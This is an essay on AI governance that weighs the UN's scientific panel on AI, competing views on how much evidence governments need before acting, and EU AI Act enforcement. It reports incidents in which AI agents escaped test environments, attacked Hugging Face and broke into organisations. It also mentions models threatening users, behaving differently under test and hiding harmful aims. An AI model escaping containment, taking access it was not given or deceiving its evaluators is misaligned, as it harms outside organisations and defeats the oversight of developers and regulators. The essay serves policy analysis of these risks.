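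Tucker and colleagues object to that verdict. They ask why the panel dwells on the failings of largely untested frameworks instead of building on rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's convention and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. They have a point, since the report discusses these rules only briefly. But they offer no evidence that the rules reduce harm, so they too judge governance by what the rules say. Much of the AI Act has also yet to take effect. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody can yet measure their effects.

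The critics also worry that dismissing existing law encourages governments to improvise. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion rather than through a process set out in statute. The case illustrates the danger of improvisation, but the panel can't have caused it, because its report came out in July.

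A better test would compare what a rule requires with what people do. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and independent databases already collect incidents from other sources. If a database contained 100 incidents that providers should have reported, and regulators had received reports of only 30, providers would have followed the rule in less than a third of those cases. This comparison would still miss incidents that nobody outside the company knew about.

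### How independent is the panel?

The Umeå researchers are mainly concerned about the panel's independence from governments and industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN Secretary-General drew up the shortlist of members, that governments appointed them, and that the panel reports in time for a diplomatic meeting whose date it does not set. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the critics describe as rooted in technology wealth) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. It also publishes no declarations of its members' interests. The critics say that none of this is evidence that the panel has been captured.

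The critics do not oppose the panel itself. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. Tech Policy Press, the website that published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The panel's documents address part of the complaint about governments. According to the United Nations report, members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. In September, after the criticism, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI added that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". That statement does not mention the critics, but it settles whether officials approve the text. It does not explain how the panel chooses its subjects. Nine people from UN bodies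 also served as rapporteurs for the July report, and the assurance about drafting staff does not cover them.

The panel has answered the concern about industry less well. In its press release, the United Nations calls the members "independent of any government, company or institution", but Barral is an executive at a company whose models the panel assesses. Such members bring knowledge that the panel could hardly get elsewhere. Readers could better judge their influence if the panel published each member's interests and recusals.

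Other scientific bodies offer models for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of its experts' interests, and the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings and reports. The IPCC collects them confidentially and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these models, together with a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They also recommend pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular report, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. Only member states and the UN can make the changes to funding and the secretariat.

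The critics also ask why the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers inequality and the scattered harms of existing systems less thoroughly. They think this emphasis resembles the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. The complaint is hard to support if emphasis is measured by space. Only one of the eight findings in the report's overview is mainly about AI agents and loss of control. Others cover languages in which AI works poorly, false information, human rights and unequal influence over AI, and two of the seven chapters on individual domains are about democracy, culture, children and well-being.

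The complaint is more accurate about the panel's publicity. The panel's web page and the co-chairs' statements begin with catastrophic harm and safeguards that cannot keep pace, and its first brief was on loss of control. The panel may have good reasons for this emphasis, since catastrophic harm would be far more severe than other harms. But it has not published how it ranks subjects, so neither its critics nor its defenders can check those reasons.

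### Government approval, line by line

Government delegates approve each IPCC Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read, line by line with the scientists in the room. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. In 2014, for example, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one of these summaries. The figures remained in the full report, which delegates do not edit line by line.

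A government that has approved every sentence of a scientific summary cannot easily reject the science in later negotiations. The UN's AI panel lacks this advantage because no government has to accept its reports. According to a United Nations page, the reports go to every member state at the same time and inform the Global Dialogue. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes a balance between scientists' need for freedom from political influence, which makes them credible, and governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities. The panel's balance currently favors scientists' freedom.

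Requiring governments to approve each line would probably make assessments of catastrophic AI risk worse. Countries with large AI companies would have reason to soften statements about loss of control, and the data would become more outdated with each round of negotiation. But assessments may neglect extreme cases even without government approval. Scientists' own caution contributed to the IPCC's relative neglect of warming above 3°C, and the AI panel's July report is vague about catastrophe even though no government approved its wording.

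### Reporting more often

An annual report on AI is out of date for most of the year. In 2024, the UN advisory body that proposed the panel suggested that the panel publish quarterly digests and occasional reports on new risks as well as an annual report. The *International AI Safety Report* has already added two short "key updates" between its annual editions, in October and November 2025.

How much this helps depends on how long each report takes to prepare. The table shows how far a report's task-length figures have fallen behind just before the next edition replaces it, again assuming that task lengths double every four to seven months.

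| Schedule | Age of data at publication | Age just before next edition | Understatement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 4 months | 16 months | 4.9 to 16 times |
| Every six months | 4 months | 10 months | 2.7 to 5.7 times |
| Every three months | 4 months | 7 months | 2.0 to 3.4 times |
| Every three months | 1 month | 4 months | 1.5 to 2.0 times |

Publishing reports every six months instead of every year removes the largest errors. Publishing quarterly helps less unless the panel also prepares each report faster, which is feasible only if the reports cover a few measurements rather than seven domains.

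Writing a full-length report every six months would be a heavy burden for members of the United Nations panel, who also have other jobs. For the July report, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings in about three months, or roughly five a week. If every report took the same effort, they would spend half of each year working at that pace. They would also have less time to consult outside experts, who the panel says should contribute more to later reports.

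Short briefs are cheaper and can be published soon after events. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach 67 days after the company disclosed it. Governments would otherwise have waited for the next annual report, due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Publishing quickly leaves less time for checking. The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", and experts had only weeks to study the detailed accounts of the breach, which OpenAI and outside investigators published in late August.

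Short briefs are quick to read but leave little room to discuss the evidence. For example, a brief on AI deception by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, hosted by the United Nations University, warns that deception can lead to loss of control, large-scale disruption and significant global risks. To decide between spending on tests and spending on emergency plans, a minister would also need to know how strong the evidence is and who disputes it.

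Briefs that follow events can also distort the agenda. In July the panel gave examples of the briefs it planned, on subjects including the environment, child safety, governance instruments and financial markets. Loss of control was not among these examples, but the breach made it the subject of the first brief. A risk that gives no visible warning, such as a pathogen designed in secret, might never prompt a brief. The panel could guard against this by fixing some topics in advance and reporting on them even when nothing has happened. A regular brief on biological misuse, for instance, could repeat the same few measurements each time, so that governments would see a change before an attack.

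## How much evidence governments need before they act

A government can have regular, up-to-date reports on AI and still not know whether they justify a new law. In July the UN Secretary-General presented the scientific panel's preliminary report and told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). But how much evidence a government needs depends on the measure. Requiring a company to report accidents needs much less justification than forbidding it to release a model. Researchers disagree most about restrictions like the latter, where the evidence dilemma is hardest to avoid.

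### Resilience instead of restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should avoid drastic measures against risks that may not exist. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability is clearly above zero and more observation would do little to estimate it more precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

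Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk doubt that any organisation would let an AI system make important decisions before it had performed well on less important ones. In their view, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They regard deception by models as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject decisions based on expected harm. They argue that car insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents and poker players can estimate them from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

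Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require reports of harmful events. They call these "no regret" policies because such measures help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour open release of models and more competition, but concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

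The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a measure needs stronger justification when it targets harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. The essay estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher. It cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking. Officials and courts eventually reversed those restrictions.

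Resilience is a more convincing answer to some dangers than to others. Better screening of synthetic biology orders would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI, but it is less clear what would contain a system that nobody could stop. More research may not settle whether models are misaligned the way it settled the risk from the asteroid YR4, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have done little to build resilience so far.

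### When a demand for evidence favours inaction

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may keep subtler prejudices that are harder to detect.

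Requiring evidence before acting is a particular problem with unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight.

They also warn that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that AI is as dangerous as tobacco, because a company facing a false alarm would also ask for more evidence.

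Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason not to delay process rules, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

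Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully enacted nine by February 2025, and the United States had fully enacted one. Some object that the rules are too burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others worry that the reports would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

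This puts them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than the titles of their papers suggest. Both groups want more transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree mainly about whether to restrict powerful models while the evidence is still weak.

### Policy that produces evidence

Casper and colleagues directed part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for risks before governments made strong policy commitments. Casper and colleagues found the article's milestones too vague to use and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

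Bommasani and several of those co-authors have since proposed more specific policies for generating evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, and they want testers to disclose who paid them, how long they had and how much access they got. Companies would have to tell the public, not only officials, more about their safety practices. The law would protect researchers who attack a model in good faith to test its safeguards, since many companies' terms of service forbid such attacks.

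The group also points out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies heavily on randomised trials, while economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe, so a government that accepted only trial evidence could never act on loss of control. It could still demand trials of narrower claims, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

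### False alarms and missed dangers

A government that acts on a false alarm loses some of the technology's benefits and may keep powers it never needed, while one that ignores a real danger lets people suffer harm it could have prevented. The following example uses invented numbers to compare the two errors.

A government is considering licences for powerful AI models. The licences would cost the economy $2 billion a year for five years. The models have a 10% chance of being dangerous. If they are, they will do $200 billion of damage over the five years without licences, $50 billion with licences from the start, or $80 billion if the licences begin a year late. A free study will show after one year whether the models are dangerous.

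| Choice | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of licences | $60 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| No licences | $200 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $88 billion | $0 | $8.8 billion |
| Wait, but the damage becomes irreversible | $200 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| License for a year, then decide | $60 billion | $2 billion | $7.8 billion |

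Five years of licences are better than none, because they cost $10 billion either way and save $150 billion if the danger is real. They would be worth it if the probability of danger were above 6.7%. But waiting is better still, because compared with the licences it adds $28 billion to the cost if the danger is real and saves $10 billion if it is not, which is much more likely.

Irreversible harm changes this result. Suppose that during the year a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall the copies. Licences would then come too late to prevent any of the damage, so waiting would be as bad as never acting. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, similarly warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay also has risks.

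One year of licences has the lowest expected cost whether or not the harm is reversible, provided that the government ends them if the study finds no danger. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about the permanent expansion of government power, and the government might keep unnecessary licences for the full five years. If the chance of that is more than 14% and the harm is reversible, waiting has a lower expected cost. If the harm is irreversible, introducing the licences is better than waiting even if the government is certain to keep them.

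The case for waiting also depends on how reliable the study is. If it detects a real danger only half the time, and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is none, the expected cost of waiting rises from $8.8 billion to $15.1 billion, slightly more than that of imposing five years of licences immediately. A government should therefore ask what it will know in a year that it doesn't know now, and whether the models could mislead the testers.

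The example cannot settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can justify the 10% probability. At 1%, doing nothing costs $2 billion in expectation, less than the $2.6 billion cost of a year of licences, even if the harm is irreversible. If the damage were a hundred times greater, five years of licences would be better than none at any probability above 0.067%. But the example does show that the choice also depends on whether a late response would still work and how easily the government can repeal its rules.

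### What the European Commission can find out

The European Union has begun to use the kind of rules that all three groups favour. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents from developers and fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. An evaluation could reveal more than the documents, because officials would not have to rely on the company's account of its own tests.

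The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments, asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Because companies sometimes did not know what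 their own agents were doing, according to Virkkunen, a duty to report cannot reveal the incidents they miss.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. That was more than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So far, the Commission therefore seems not to have conducted its own evaluation in these cases, which is the law's strongest means of producing evidence.

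The law may also miss early warnings. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, regulators might hear about an agent that escaped but not about 50 others that nearly did. The near misses would be better evidence of whether the danger was growing, because there would be more of them.

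The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also warns of under-reporting and cites the Medicare breach as an example. It notes that the Act lets EU regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts. The public has no such access, so independent researchers may be unable to check the Commission's conclusions.

### Audits and outside evaluators

Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. An auditor could find out whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which outsiders can't learn from its published policies. But the first results will come at least 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face. At the growth rates described earlier, leading systems could by then complete software tasks five to 19 times as long as they could at the time of the attack. An audit of procedures goes out of date more slowly than a test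 of a model's abilities, so it could still be useful, but it will come too late for a government that has to decide in 2027.

Outside evaluators could provide evidence sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let them work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. They could then examine models long before release, including any that the company never sells. Virkkunen says the AI Act already requires outside experts to test very capable models, so the pledges would add most if they covered testing long before release. But the pledges are voluntary, and others will learn little unless the evaluators may publish unfavourable results without the company's permission.

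Some people who oppose stricter controls support evaluation before release. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described voluntary commitments to such evaluation as a relatively mild intervention that could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities.

### What the Hugging Face attack showed

OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack showed that agents can harm an outside organisation without anyone instructing them to, and that a leading developer's containment can fail. It did not show that agents can cause mass death or that people would be unable to stop more capable ones, and it provided no evidence about biological weapons.

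All three groups had set out their positions before the attack, which gives some support to each. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that people contained the agents and that better security would have helped. Anthropic's incidents also support the point about security. According to KultureGeek, a testing partner mistakenly gave Anthropic's model real internet access, and the model got into three organisations, partly through weak passwords.

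But the attack is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI systems must earn access to important decisions by behaving well on smaller tasks. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face without being given it, and they did so during a test, when developers are supposed to be able to find unreliable systems safely.

The Commission's incomplete information is the more useful evidence for Casper and colleagues because it supports their case for mandatory reporting and independent assessment. It gives much less support to licences or bans, for which they set a higher standard. The attack also differs from their Challenger example because this time a visible failure came before any catastrophe. Bommasani's group had already complained that AI lacks precise standards for what counts as a reportable incident and who must report it, and the companies' uneven disclosures over the summer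 support that complaint.

People in government and industry also drew different lessons. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that companies' warnings of extinction may be partly marketing, but she considers AI-assisted biological weapons a possible future danger. According to krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that the incidents had been small because the systems were not yet very powerful. He thought future incidents could be large within a few years unless companies did more. His explanation is plausible, but a few incidents from one summer cannot show how damage grows with capability.

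### Findings that should change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor should become more willing to restrict models if agents keep escaping after companies have fixed ordinary security failures. The same applies if outside evaluators find that models hide harmful aims in everyday use and that methods for detecting this are falling behind. Either finding would weaken their claim that deception is an engineering problem developers can manage.

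People who favour early restrictions should become less worried if escapes grow rarer as models become more capable. To measure this, regulators need to know how often companies run agents as well as how often something goes wrong. If a company reports ten escapes in a million runs one year and 40 in eight million the next, the rate has halved even though the number of escapes has quadrupled. For biological weapons, large trials could test whether novices with an AI model do better at the relevant laboratory work than novices with a search engine. If they did not, the case for restricting models on those grounds would be much weaker, at least until more capable models appeared.

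Those who want policy to focus first on producing evidence should reconsider if the reports keep arriving after the decisions they were meant to inform. Bommasani's group suggests that governments agree in advance how they will respond to particular findings, so that people who disagree about the likely results can still agree on a plan. For example, a government could commit to delaying a model's release if independent testers find that it doubles novices' success at a dangerous task. The government would also need to set a deadline for the test and impose a temporary restriction if the developer refuses access. Otherwise, the developer could avoid the delay by blocking the test.
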